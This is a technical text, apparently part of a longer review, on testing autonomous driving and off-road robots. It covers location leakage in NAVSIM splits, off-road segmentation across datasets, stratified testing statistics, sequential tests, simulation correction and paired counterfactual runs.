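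Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They redrew the boundaries so that each area of a city belongs to only one set, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. All four cities still appear in every set, and the training set is nearly the same size as before.

They trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the geographic split. They scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on, because the two splits' own test sets contain different scenes and comparing results across them would have been misleading. The version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places, while the geographic version had not.

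DiffusionDrive uses cameras and LiDAR, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP has no sensors and plans from the car's own motion. Because it cannot recognise a place, it serves as a check on whether other differences between the training sets affect the results.

| Model | Score, original split | Score, geographic split | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
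|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 (a gain) |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns divide the scenes by whether a drive in the original training data had passed within 5 m in the same direction. The models that use sensors lost points at places where one had, and lost little or nothing elsewhere. This pattern would be expected if the original split rewards familiarity with particular places, since better driving in general would have raised scores at the other places too.

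Only 1,172 scenes had no earlier training drive nearby, and 739 of them are in Singapore, so the last column is based on limited data. The pattern still holds within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, except that DrivoR's result in Boston is too uncertain to count. LTF's gain comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. The results for DiffusionDrive and LTF are averages over three training runs, and the loss appeared in every pairing of runs. DrivoR and Ego-MLP had one run on each split.

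The average score fell by a few points, mostly because more plans failed completely. The share of scenes with a score of zero about doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. In the other scenes, the average fell by at most 1.4 points.

### Evidence that the models follow remembered routes

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of the road around the car, and about 65% of the mapped area is hidden from the cameras. A model that relies on its cameras should map the hidden areas less accurately. DiffusionDrive's overlap with the true road was 0.659 in visible areas and 0.654 in hidden ones after training on the original split, compared with 0.538 and 0.480 after training on the geographic split. The version trained on the original split mapped lane centre lines more accurately in hidden areas than in visible ones. Both models use only the current moment's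 sensor data, so Poh and colleagues conclude that the hidden detail must come from training drives through the same place.

The planned routes show the same dependence. At a wide Boston intersection without lane markings, the original versions of both models followed the one path that all the training drives had taken. The geographic version of LTF turned right, out of the drivable area, and the geographic version of DiffusionDrive drifted left. On a Las Vegas road, the original versions followed a slight bend that the training drives had taken, although neither the camera images nor the lane lines indicated it. The geographic versions went straight and hit a vehicle in the simulation.

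These are chosen examples, but two other results support them. Training the models without map labels did not remove the loss, so the map task does not cause the memorisation. On scenes from its training data, the original DiffusionDrive led the geographic version by about 7 points, almost the same as its 6.9-point lead on new scenes at familiar places. This means that, on this benchmark, training at a place helped nearly as much as training on the scene itself.

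In an earlier experiment, however, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, and the model's score there on NAVSIM's second version rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Removing two simulated towns from the training data for another benchmark made almost no difference. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for the model's scores.

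Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the first version of NAVSIM. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of places may not account for the whole drop. The two experiments used different models and scenes. NAVSIM's second version also adds artificial views from positions off the recorded path, where a remembered route may be less useful. Nobody has yet run an experiment to separate these explanations.

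Löwens and colleagues also showed that some tests depend little on the current scene. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same location, so the planner could not see the traffic around it. It still scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras. On Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark with longer routes and more interaction with traffic, it scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras. A geographic split would not fix this weakness in NAVSIM, because a model can still score well at a new place by perceiving the road and ignoring the traffic.

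### Separating the same place from a similar place

A test site can be far from every training site and still look much like one of them. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) measured distance and resemblance separately for online mapping, which means drawing lane lines, crossings and road edges from a car's sensors as it drives. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) had already proposed geographic splits for two road datasets used in this work, nuScenes and Argoverse 2.

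For each test scene v, the researchers calculated the distance to the nearest training scene t:

d(v) = minₜ dist(v, t)

They also calculated s(v), the difference in shape between the scene's road map and the most similar map in the training data. They paired the lines in the two maps, measured the distance between the lines in each pair, and added a penalty for unpaired lines. In nuScenes the two measures had a correlation of 0.72, so nearby scenes usually had similar roads. A simple comparison of near and far scenes would mix the effects of distance and road shape.

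To isolate the effect of place, they chose near and far scenes with matching values of s(v), using 5 m as the boundary. They then compared the median error M of the predicted lines:

O_loc = (M_far − M_near) / M_near

The mapping model MapTRv2 had 25% higher error at places far from the training sites in nuScenes, and 7% higher error in Argoverse 2. For another model, MapQR, the increases were 57% and 14%. Error was lower at familiar places even when the road shapes were equally familiar.

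Using only the far scenes isolates the effect of road shape. In these scenes, MapTRv2's median error on nuScenes rose by about 0.21 m for each extra metre of difference in road shape, s(v). New road shapes therefore caused errors unrelated to recognising a location.

The researchers also split the data so that road shapes in the training and test sets differed as much as possible. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 64.0 on the original split, between 49.5 and 57.6 on two geographic splits, and 34.1 on the split by shape. The test scenes differ between splits, so some of the drop may come from harder scenes. Even so, a geographic split can be an easy test when the same kinds of road lie on both sides of the boundary.

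The same reasoning applies to terrain conditions as to road shape. A forest track 50 km away is a new place, but it may have the same gravel and slope as the training tracks. A good score there supports using the robot on similar tracks, but doesn't show how it would perform on wet clay.

### Crossing from one off-road dataset to another

Testing on a different dataset guarantees new places, but it also changes other things. In 2024 Hagmanns and colleagues trained an image model called GANav on several off-road datasets and tested each version on all of them. RUGD contains pictures taken by a small wheeled robot on trails and in creeks, parks and villages. GOOSE comes from an off-road vehicle in Germany, and GOOSE-Ex adds images from the excavator and walking robot. The model sorted the ground into six groups: smooth, rough, bumpy, forbidden, obstacle and background. The table gives mIoU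 in percent.

| Training data | Tested on RUGD | Tested on RELLIS-3D | Tested on GOOSE | Tested on GOOSE-Ex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUGD | 89.08 | 24.76 | 17.74 | 22.95 |
| RELLIS-3D | 15.38 | 74.44 | 17.87 | 19.74 |
| GOOSE | 21.59 | 36.86 | 37.99 | 31.45 |
| GOOSE, then GOOSE-Ex | 29.35 | 45.56 | 41.36 | 54.89 |

The model trained on RUGD scored 89.08 on RUGD and 24.76 on RELLIS-3D. The model trained on RELLIS-3D scored 74.44 on RELLIS-3D and 15.38 on RUGD. Terrain is only one possible cause of these drops. Hagmanns and colleagues take the high scores on the training datasets as a sign that scenes within each dataset vary little, so part of each drop may come from how easy it is to score well on the dataset used for training.

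The cameras, robots and labels also differ. *COARSE* (2025) lists sand, mulch and rock-bed as ground classes in RUGD, whereas RELLIS-3D has dirt and mud. Paved and gravel trails fill about 11% of the labelled area in RUGD and 1% in RELLIS-3D. Merging the labels into six groups gives both datasets the same class names, but their annotators may still have drawn boundaries differently. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes thick or ambiguous boundaries between terrain classes in RUGD and substantial label noise in RELLIS-3D.

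The GOOSE results help to separate these causes because GOOSE and GOOSE-Ex follow the same labelling rules. Adding GOOSE-Ex training data raised the score on the GOOSE-Ex test from 31.45 to 54.89. That 23-point gain could reflect new terrain, cameras and viewpoints, including the excavator camera's view of mostly ground, but not different labelling rules. On the RELLIS-3D test, where the labelling rules also differ, the RUGD model scored 50 points below the RELLIS-3D model. Labels may account for some of the extra gap, but the two comparisons use different datasets, so subtracting one gap from the other would not measure the effect of labels.

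### Holding out combinations of conditions

*OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of missing conditions more directly. It uses two off-road datasets, ORFD and ORAD-3D, which label each pixel as traversable or not. ORFD covers woodland, farmland, grassland and countryside in sun, rain, fog and snow, according to *ROD* (2025), which presents one of the models compared. A test scene counts as unknown if its combination of weather, time of day and road type never occurred in training. The table again gives mIoU in percent.

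| Model | ORFD, known | ORFD, unknown | ORAD-3D, known | ORAD-3D, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.25 | 68.42 | 88.29 | 85.83 |
| M2F2-Net | 91.31 | 69.01 | 89.60 | 86.67 |
| ROD | 93.73 | 88.81 | 77.29 | 69.42 |
| OT-Drive | 95.42 | 95.16 | 90.93 | 89.89 |

OT-Drive, which uses descriptions of the scene's conditions to guide its predictions, lost about one point or less on the unknown combinations. The other models lost between 2 and 24 points, and their losses varied between datasets. OFF-Net lost 24 points on ORFD and only 2.5 on ORAD-3D, while ROD lost more on ORAD-3D. The small number of scenes is a likely reason. ORFD's roughly 700 unknown test images come from two scenes, and ORAD-3D has four unknown scenes, so one difficult scene could produce much of a drop.

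The researchers also trained on ORFD and tested on ORAD-3D without further training. On known combinations, OFF-Net scored 88.24, almost exactly its score after training on ORAD-3D itself, so changing datasets barely affected it when conditions were familiar. On unknown combinations, it scored 72.85 and OT-Drive scored 89.79. Both datasets have the same lead author and use the same simple labels, which supports the view that differences in labels and cameras explain part of the much larger drops between RUGD and RELLIS-3D. Deciding only whether ground is traversable is also easier than sorting it into six groups.

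### Checking a split

Engineers can first calculate d(v) for every test frame from the recorded positions. They should report the share of frames within several distances, such as 5 m, 50 m and 500 m, because an average can hide a cluster of test frames on the training route. When the sensors cover a wide area, the overlap between the areas covered is more informative than the distance between vehicles. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), a road-mapping study, counts a test scene as inside the training area if at least 80% of its mapped area overlaps with training coverage, and outside if at most 20% does. The difference in scores between the two groups was modest when the model mapped an area of 60 × 30 m and much larger at 100 × 50 m.

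Positions can be wrong or missing, especially under trees, so the next check uses the images. A general-purpose image network can turn each picture into a list of numbers, and a search can find the training picture closest to each test picture. People should look at the closest pairs, since two different stretches of grass may look alike. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a study of aerial images, instead uses such numbers to train a simple classifier to tell training images from test images, and flags the split if the classifier does well. For a random split, a flag is a warning that the two sets differ by accident. For a held-out site, engineers should expect some difference and need to find out whether it comes from the terrain or the camera.

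Overlap does not always raise scores, so its effect has to be measured. *Fields of The World* (2024), which maps farm fields from satellite images, compared test patches that border training patches with those that do not. It found no significant difference in any country.

The last check is to train the same model on two splits, one with overlapping places and one without, using similar amounts of data. Both versions should be scored on the same frames, none of which either version trained on. Let G_near be the overlapping version's lead at places near its training data, and G_far its lead elsewhere. The benefit of familiar places is then

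E = G_near − G_far

For DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, E = 6.9 − 0.7 = 6.2 points. Subtracting G_far removes any general advantage one training set has over the other. The near and far frames should contain similar terrain conditions, or E will include the effect of terrain. The uncertainty estimate should come from resampling whole drives, as Poh and colleagues did, because frames from the same drive are not independent.

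## Testing each terrain condition separately

A test at a held-out site can still miss failures on a terrain condition if only two or three runs cross that terrain. In stratified testing, engineers test each condition separately, with enough runs in each, and report each result on its own. The statistics come from survey sampling and apply to any robot. But researchers have mostly tried the newer methods, which require less testing, on robot arms, so the reductions they measured may not hold for vehicles on rough ground.

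### Before the first run

Testers start from the list of conditions in the operational design domain. Before any run, they write down the minimum number of runs for each condition and what counts as a failure. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, recommends fixing the conditions in advance and reporting the result for the weakest condition alongside the overall result.

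Tests of a ground robot should count at least collisions, getting stuck, human interventions and needless refusals as failures, because counting only collisions would miss many of them. In *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (Sun, Pong and Wang, 2026), a robot with wheeled legs could avoid every obstacle and still be a few centimetres or degrees out of line when it reached a ledge. An early version of the system stalled at the first ledge in both of its full-speed runs.

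With a time limit, a robot that gets stuck is recorded as a failure. In the off-road simulations of *ProTrav* (2026), a run succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal in time without rolling over or falling. Interventions need a written rule too, because operators differ in when they take over. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) tested an all-terrain vehicle on five courses. It counts an intervention when the vehicle is about to drive into lethal terrain or commits to a route from which it would have to double back.

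Refusals are easy to leave out by accident. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026), a study of simulated robots, measures position error only when a model proposes a point that the robot can drive to. It warns that this lowers the reported error of a model that often fails to propose one. Similarly, a robot that refuses half of the muddy tracks and crosses the rest has a failure rate of 0% on the tracks it attempted, but 50% across all the tracks if every track was passable. Testers can check whether a track is passable by driving the same robot over it by hand. Even when refusals count as failures, testers should count them separately from missed hazards.

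The success rate also depends on where a run is counted as finished. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) reviews trials of self-flying drones that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 2016 and 2017. A drone counted as reaching the goal only if all three cameras around the goal had it in view. In the first trial over natural terrain, drones reached the goal in 39 of 136 runs (29%), but reached the goal and returned to the start in only 19 (14%).

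Testers should also randomise the order of the runs. If they do all the pavement runs in the morning and all the mud runs in the late afternoon, the effects of low sun and a drained battery will look like effects of mud. Wheels also cut ruts, so a patch of mud will have changed between the first run and the twentieth. When moving the robot between sites takes hours, testers can instead randomise the order of site visits and return to each site on several days.

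### A test of 400 runs

Suppose an invented delivery robot makes 400 test runs, mostly on pavement.

| Condition | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 340 | 5 | 1.5% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Gravel | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| Mud | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| All runs | 400 | 17 | 4.25% | 2.7% to 6.7% |

The total of 4.25% gives no hint that the robot fails on mud two times in five. The intervals are Wilson score intervals, which *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends over the simplest formula for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. For an observed rate r̂ in n runs, the limits are

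[r̂ + z²/2n ± z √( r̂(1 − r̂)/n + z²/4n² )] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For mud, r̂ = 0.4 and n = 20, so the middle of the interval is (0.4 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.416 and the half-width is 0.197. The limits are therefore 0.219 and 0.613. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time, if the runs are independent. Twenty runs are too few to say whether the robot fails on a quarter of muddy tracks or more than half. They are enough to show that mud is much worse than pavement.

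Now suppose the robot will work in a district where 50% of trips are on pavement, 20% on gravel and 30% on mud. Weighting each rate by its share of the deployment mix gives

R = 0.50 × 0.0147 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.147

The expected failure rate is about 14.7%, roughly three and a half times the overall rate in testing. It is far above the interval of 2.7% to 6.7% for all runs because that interval accounts for chance but not for a change in the terrain mix.

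The new figure needs its own interval. With nₖ runs on condition k, an approximate 95% margin is

1.96 √( Σₖ pₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ )

or 6.7 percentage points here, so the rate in the district could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the 20 mud runs. Another thousand runs on pavement would barely narrow the range.

The DARPA trials show the value of separate figures. Drones reached the goal in 59% of runs in a warehouse, 29% and 36% in two trials over natural terrain, and 16% on courses that combined indoor and outdoor flight. Pooling all 812 runs would give 31%, about half the warehouse rate and twice the rate on the combined courses. The organisers made each trial harder than the last, so the differences are not due to the surroundings alone.

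### How many runs are enough

A condition with no failures still has an uncertain failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, testers need enough runs that a robot with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 473.

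Solving the same equation for r gives the highest failure rate consistent with n runs without a failure, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, uses this formula to plan its run counts. After 20 runs on mud without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Sun and colleagues' robot completed all six of its runs on competition day, over a 271 m route with stairs and ledges. Even if those runs were independent, its true failure rate could be as high as 39%. In simulation, their robot never fell in 180 climbs after being pushed off course before stairs, so the upper limit on its fall rate in the simulated scene is 1.7%.

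The number of runs needed depends on what the testers want to know about a condition. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey about robot hands, gives the requirements for estimating a rate, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* covers comparing two systems.

| Aim for one condition | Independent runs |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 10% | 29 |
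| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 20 percentage points | 21 |
| Estimate it to within 10 points | 93 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 381 |
| Show that the rate is below 5%, with no failures | 59 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, with no failures | 299 |
| Tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70% | 354 for each system |

Published tests are often much smaller. *ProTrav* reports ten trials per setting, as does *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms. *RoboLab* notes that ten trials leave a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, so it compares systems on their totals across many tasks rather than on each task. Pooling terrain results in the same way would produce the overall average that stratified testing is meant to break down by condition.

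### How the intervals can mislead

All of these run counts assume that the runs are independent. Twenty runs down one muddy bank mostly show how the robot performs on that bank, and runs on the same day also share light, temperature and sensor calibration. The effective sample size formula used for video frames applies here too. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, 300 runs come from 15 sessions of 20 runs each. If the correlation between runs in a session is only 0.1, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 103 independent runs.

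Suppose the 20 mud runs came from four banks, with five runs on each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same bank. The effective sample size would be 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7, and the interval for mud would widen from 22–61% to about 14–74%. If all 20 runs came from one bank, the data would not be enough to estimate that correlation. Five runs on each of ten banks give a more reliable estimate for mud than fifty runs on one bank.

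Repeated runs of one trained model also miss the variation that comes from retraining. Running the same training program again with different random numbers may produce a model that does better or worse on mud. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, notes that its intervals cover only the variation between runs of one trained model.

Choosing the conditions after seeing the failures can also mislead testers. If they define a condition to fit the runs that failed, its failure rate will be high even if the failures happened by chance. Merging conditions can hide a problem. For example, combining gravel and mud into "unpaved" gives 12 failures in 60 runs, or 20%, which looks much better than 40%. Searching the results for unexpected patterns is still worthwhile, provided testers confirm any pattern with new runs before reporting a rate for it.

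Testing many conditions produces some alarming results by chance. If 12 conditions each have a true failure rate of 10% and each is tested in 20 runs, there is an 82% chance that at least one will show four or more failures, at least double its true rate. Intervals have the same problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the example of 12 methods scored in seven ways, which makes 84 intervals. If these are independent 95% intervals, about four will miss the true value.

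The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the comparisons. To claim that all 12 conditions have failure rates below 1%, with 95% confidence in the whole set of claims, testers would divide 0.05 by 12. Each condition would then need 546 failure-free runs instead of 299. A team that only wants to decide where to look next can skip the correction and repeat the tests on the worst few conditions.

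A condition can also be too broad to show which combination of attributes the robot fails on. Suppose 12 of the mud runs were on flat ground, with one failure, and eight were on steep ground, with seven. The failure rate is 8% on flat mud and 88% on steep mud, but 40% for mud as a whole. The estimate for the district is also wrong unless the share of its muddy trips on steep ground matches the share in the test. If 80% of its muddy trips are on steep ground, the district's expected failure rate is 24%, not 14.7%.

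Splitting conditions to avoid this leaves fewer runs in each, so the interval for steep mud is wide, from 53% to 98%. If the testers thought of the split only after seeing the failures, they also need new runs to confirm it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Most teams can do only a limited number of test runs and have to divide them among the terrain conditions. They can match the proportions of each terrain in deployment, give every condition the same number of runs, or put more runs where the risk is greater.

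One version of the risk-based approach, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It makes the number of runs on each condition proportional to

pₖ √( rₖ(1 − rₖ) )

A condition gets more runs if the robot will meet it often and its outcomes are hard to predict. The formula needs a rough value for each rₖ, which can come from a small pilot test. The next table shows how 400 runs would be divided for the same district, using the rates from the first test as the pilot values. The figures in brackets are the half-widths of the 95% intervals in percentage points, assuming the rates stay the same.

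| Division | Pavement | Gravel | Mud | Rate for the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 340 (±1.4) | 40 (±9.5) | 20 (±19.7) | ±6.7 |
| By deployment mix | 200 (±1.9) | 80 (±6.7) | 120 (±8.6) | ±3.1 |
| Equal | 134 (±2.4) | 133 (±5.2) | 133 (±8.2) | ±2.9 |
| Neyman | 90 (±3.1) | 90 (±6.3) | 220 (±6.4) | ±2.6 |

All three planned divisions estimate the overall rate more than twice as well as the original test, with little difference among them, but they differ more on rare conditions. If flooded track made up 1% of trips, dividing 400 runs by deployment mix would give it four runs, while dividing them equally among four conditions would give it 100. Equal division is better for comparing conditions, or when nobody knows the deployment mix.

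Neyman allocation treats every failure as equally bad, but a robot that gets stuck on gravel only needs collecting, while one that slides down a bank may hit someone. Testers who can estimate the harm a failure would cause in each condition can weight that condition's allocation by it, which gives the most precise estimate of expected harm. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum number of runs for every condition, so that none goes untested because someone guessed it was safe, and then allocate the remaining runs according to risk.

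### RISC: picking test frames by risk

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) applies a similar idea, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), to stored images from road driving. When only some images can be checked in detail, the method aims to choose those most likely to reveal dangerous failures. A slice is a subset of the data with some risky feature, such as darkness or glare. Each slice's weight rises with how serious it would be to miss a hazard, how often the condition occurs, how hard the hazard is to detect, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and the images with the highest scores form the test set.

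Hüger tried this with a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images from a car's front camera. Hüger used simple measurements to tag images as dark, blurred or glaring, and the detector's own output to tag those with small pedestrians, crowds, or people close to vehicles. Hüger then compared three ways of picking 200 images. An image counted as a critical failure if the detector missed a pedestrian and the image belonged to at least one slice.

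| Selection of 200 images | Images with a critical failure | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple human rules | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

The rise from 34.0% to 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, because risk scoring mainly avoided images that could not count as critical failures. These were the 634 of the 1,000 images that belonged to no slice. A random selection would contain about 73 images that could count, and the random selection in the test had 68 critical failures, so the detector missed someone in most of the eligible images however they were chosen.

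These percentages don't measure how often the detector fails in ordinary driving, and Hüger warns against reading them that way. The highest-scoring images are a deliberately unusual sample, and reweighting cannot correct for this because images below the cutoff had no chance of selection. The share of pedestrians missed was lower in the high-risk set. That set contained more images in which the detector had found someone, partly because three of the tags depend on the detector's output. If the detector misses everyone in an image, the image cannot get those tags and may score zero.

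Risk scoring also cannot find conditions that are barely in the data. Of the 1,000 images, two were dark and three had glare. The high-risk set contained both dark images but none with glare. Hüger's rule is to report such results and state that the evidence for those slices is weak. The paper also suggests adding quotas for each slice and a random sample for comparison, which would bring RISC close to stratified testing. If the slices don't overlap and testers pick randomly within each one, they can reweight the results to match the mix of conditions in deployment.

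### Stopping a comparison early

Engineers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, and may not need a precise failure rate for either. A conventional test fixes the number of runs in advance. If the result is unclear, the team cannot add runs and test again, because each extra test is another chance to mistake luck for improvement. Sequential tests account for this repeated testing, so the team can check the results as it adds runs.

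*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies whose runs either succeed or fail. Evaluators set a maximum number of runs and the false-alarm risk they will accept, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk over the possible stopping points. It computes in advance which tallies of successes justify stopping at each point and which require another run of both policies.

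STEP saves more trials when the two success rates are further apart. On a robot arm folding a towel, one policy succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 92%. STEP needed 19 to 23 of the 50 trials the researchers had run of each policy to tell them apart. They also compared one policy on familiar and unfamiliar objects, much like comparing one robot on gravel and on mud. The success rates were 80% and 28%, and 8 to 13 trials on each type of object were enough. When two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials, STEP had reached no decision after 100 trials of each. Its largest saving over other sequential tests was 32%.

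A success-or-failure test treats a robot that gets stuck just before the goal the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, which works with partial credit between 0 and 1. The evidence X that the new policy is better starts at 1. After each pair of runs, N-SCORE updates it to

Xₙ₊₁ = (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)) Xₙ

where r_new and r_old are here the two scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier runs. With ξ = 0.5, a pair in which the new policy finishes the route and the old one covers 40% of it multiplies X by 1.3. The test stops when X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

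On five simulated robot-arm tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 runs, compared with 1,280 for STEP, which used only success and failure, and 2,000 for a fixed-size test. On five real tasks, the three methods needed 286, 376 and 500 runs, respectively. For a ground robot, partial credit could be the share of the route completed. This would measure progress better than safety, since a robot that rolls over after covering 90% of a route would score 0.9.

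Both tests assume that runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations throughout. Testing all the gravel first and the mud later breaks that assumption, and the comparison might stop before the robot reaches any mud. Running a separate sequential test for each condition avoids this, with the permitted error divided among the tests. Early stopping also leaves the estimated failure rates very uncertain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends Wilson intervals only when the number of runs is fixed. For tests that stop early, it recommends a confidence sequence, which stays valid at every stopping point.

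### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are cheap but biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the bias with a small number of real runs. They recreate the situation of each real run in the simulator and compare the two outcomes. If Yᵢ is the result of real run i, fᵢ the result of its simulated twin, and fⱼ the result of one of N extra simulated runs, the simplest version of their estimate is

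R̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose a robot fails in 25% of 1,000 simulated runs on mud. It also fails in 24 of 60 real runs, while simulations of the same 60 runs fail 17 times. The simulator underestimates the failure rate by 7/60, or 11.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 36.7%. The interval around that estimate has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from only 60 pairs and can't be removed by running more simulations.

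The method helps only if the difference Y − f varies less than Y alone. If real and simulated results have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the real results, so ρ must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms that picked up and placed objects. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to produce an equally narrow interval. For another, the correlation was 0.59, and the method needed just over 20% fewer.

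They then repeated the second test without the starting position that was hard both in reality and in simulation, leaving three. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had distinguished the hard position from the easier ones, but it could not predict which trials from the easier positions would fail.

The same thing could happen with terrain. A simulator in which mud is harder than pavement may show a good correlation over all runs and still be useless for predicting which muddy tracks will stop the robot. Testers should therefore check the correlation within each condition, particularly on mud and loose sand.

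The method also assumes that the real and simulated situations are random draws from the same population. This was only approximately true in the experiments, because most of the simulated objects came from a public collection and the real ones were mainly toy kitchen items. For a farm robot, simulated hills would break the assumption unless they resembled those on the farm.

### A controlled testbed

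Outdoors, testers cannot schedule wet weather or restore a slope to its exact earlier state. Verti-Arena, an indoor area for off-road tests, gives them more control (Chen, Datar and colleagues, 2025, *Verti-Arena*). It measures 8 × 8 m, with height differences of up to 0.7 m, and combines ten types of terrain, including boulders, pebbles, grass, sand and stone dust. Eight motion-capture cameras record the vehicle's position, which avoids the GPS errors that trees and hills cause outdoors. Research groups elsewhere can run experiments through a web page.

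Staff can move the stones, remove turf and lay wooden bars as bridges. This lets them repeat a layout exactly, or build several layouts of the same condition so that the runs do not all depend on one slope. The terrain types are mixed, as in nature, with grass growing between stones and pebbles filling the gaps between flagstones. A route across the whole arena therefore crosses several conditions, and testers who want a failure rate for each condition would need to keep runs within one zone or record where each failure happened.

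Chen and colleagues collected driving data in five zones with a remote-controlled vehicle about half a metre long. They trained a separate neural network on each zone to predict the vehicle's motion from its current state and the driver's commands. Each network generally predicted best in the zone it was trained on, which suggests that the zones differ in how the vehicle moves on them as well as in how they look. Prediction error was highest on boulders, followed by pebbles, stone dust, grass and flagstones. The order could be different for navigation failures.

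The arena has no mud or standing water, and soft surfaces cover only about 10% of it. The arena can help researchers compare small vehicles on rocks and steep ground, but the delivery robot in the example would still need to be tested in mud outdoors.

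## Changing only the terrain and comparing the outcomes

Testing each terrain condition separately can show that a robot fails more often on wet ground than on dry ground, but it can't show that the water causes the extra failures. The wet tracks might also be steeper, or lie under trees that block GPS. In counterfactual testing, engineers run the same case twice, changing only one terrain factor between runs, and compare the outcomes.

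Let Y(c, t, ω) be the outcome of a run. The case c fixes the start, the goal and the surroundings, and t is the level of the terrain factor. The random seed ω is a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. If the policy is the same in both runs, the effect of changing the factor from a to b is

Δ(c) = Y(c, b, ω) − Y(c, a, ω)

The outcome Y might be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, or a measurement such as stopping distance or clearance from a ditch. The average of Δ(c) over many cases is the average effect of changing the terrain.

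### Why run cases in pairs

A sharp bend or a badly mounted camera is present in both runs, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. Pairing the runs also makes the comparison more precise. For example, a robot could drive each of 100 simulated routes twice, once dry and once wet.

| | Succeeds when wet | Fails when wet |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when dry | 76 | 14 |
| Fails when dry | 2 | 8 |

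The robot fails on 10 of the 100 routes when they are dry and on 22 when they are wet. Water therefore raises the failure rate by 12 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. If testers had used a different set of 100 routes for the wet runs, the same failure rates would have given a margin of 10 points.

The robot did better on two routes when the terrain was wet, although the average doesn't show this. Damp sand can be firmer than dry sand, so this could be a real effect, but it could also be chance. A shared seed does not remove all randomness, because once the two runs diverge, the same random numbers apply to different situations. Testers can repeat each pair with several seeds. They can also run some cases twice with different seeds and the same terrain, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance.

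The average effect, like an overall failure rate, depends on the mix of terrain in the cases, since water may matter little on flat gravel and a great deal on a clay bank.

### Which changes should matter

A cloud passing over dry gravel does not affect the grip of the wheels, so the robot should drive much as before. If the gravel freezes or someone digs a ditch across the track, the robot should slow down, take another route or stop. Nearly identical behaviour is therefore reassuring when only the light has changed, but worrying when the ground has. The direction of the change matters too, since swerving towards the ditch would also produce a difference.

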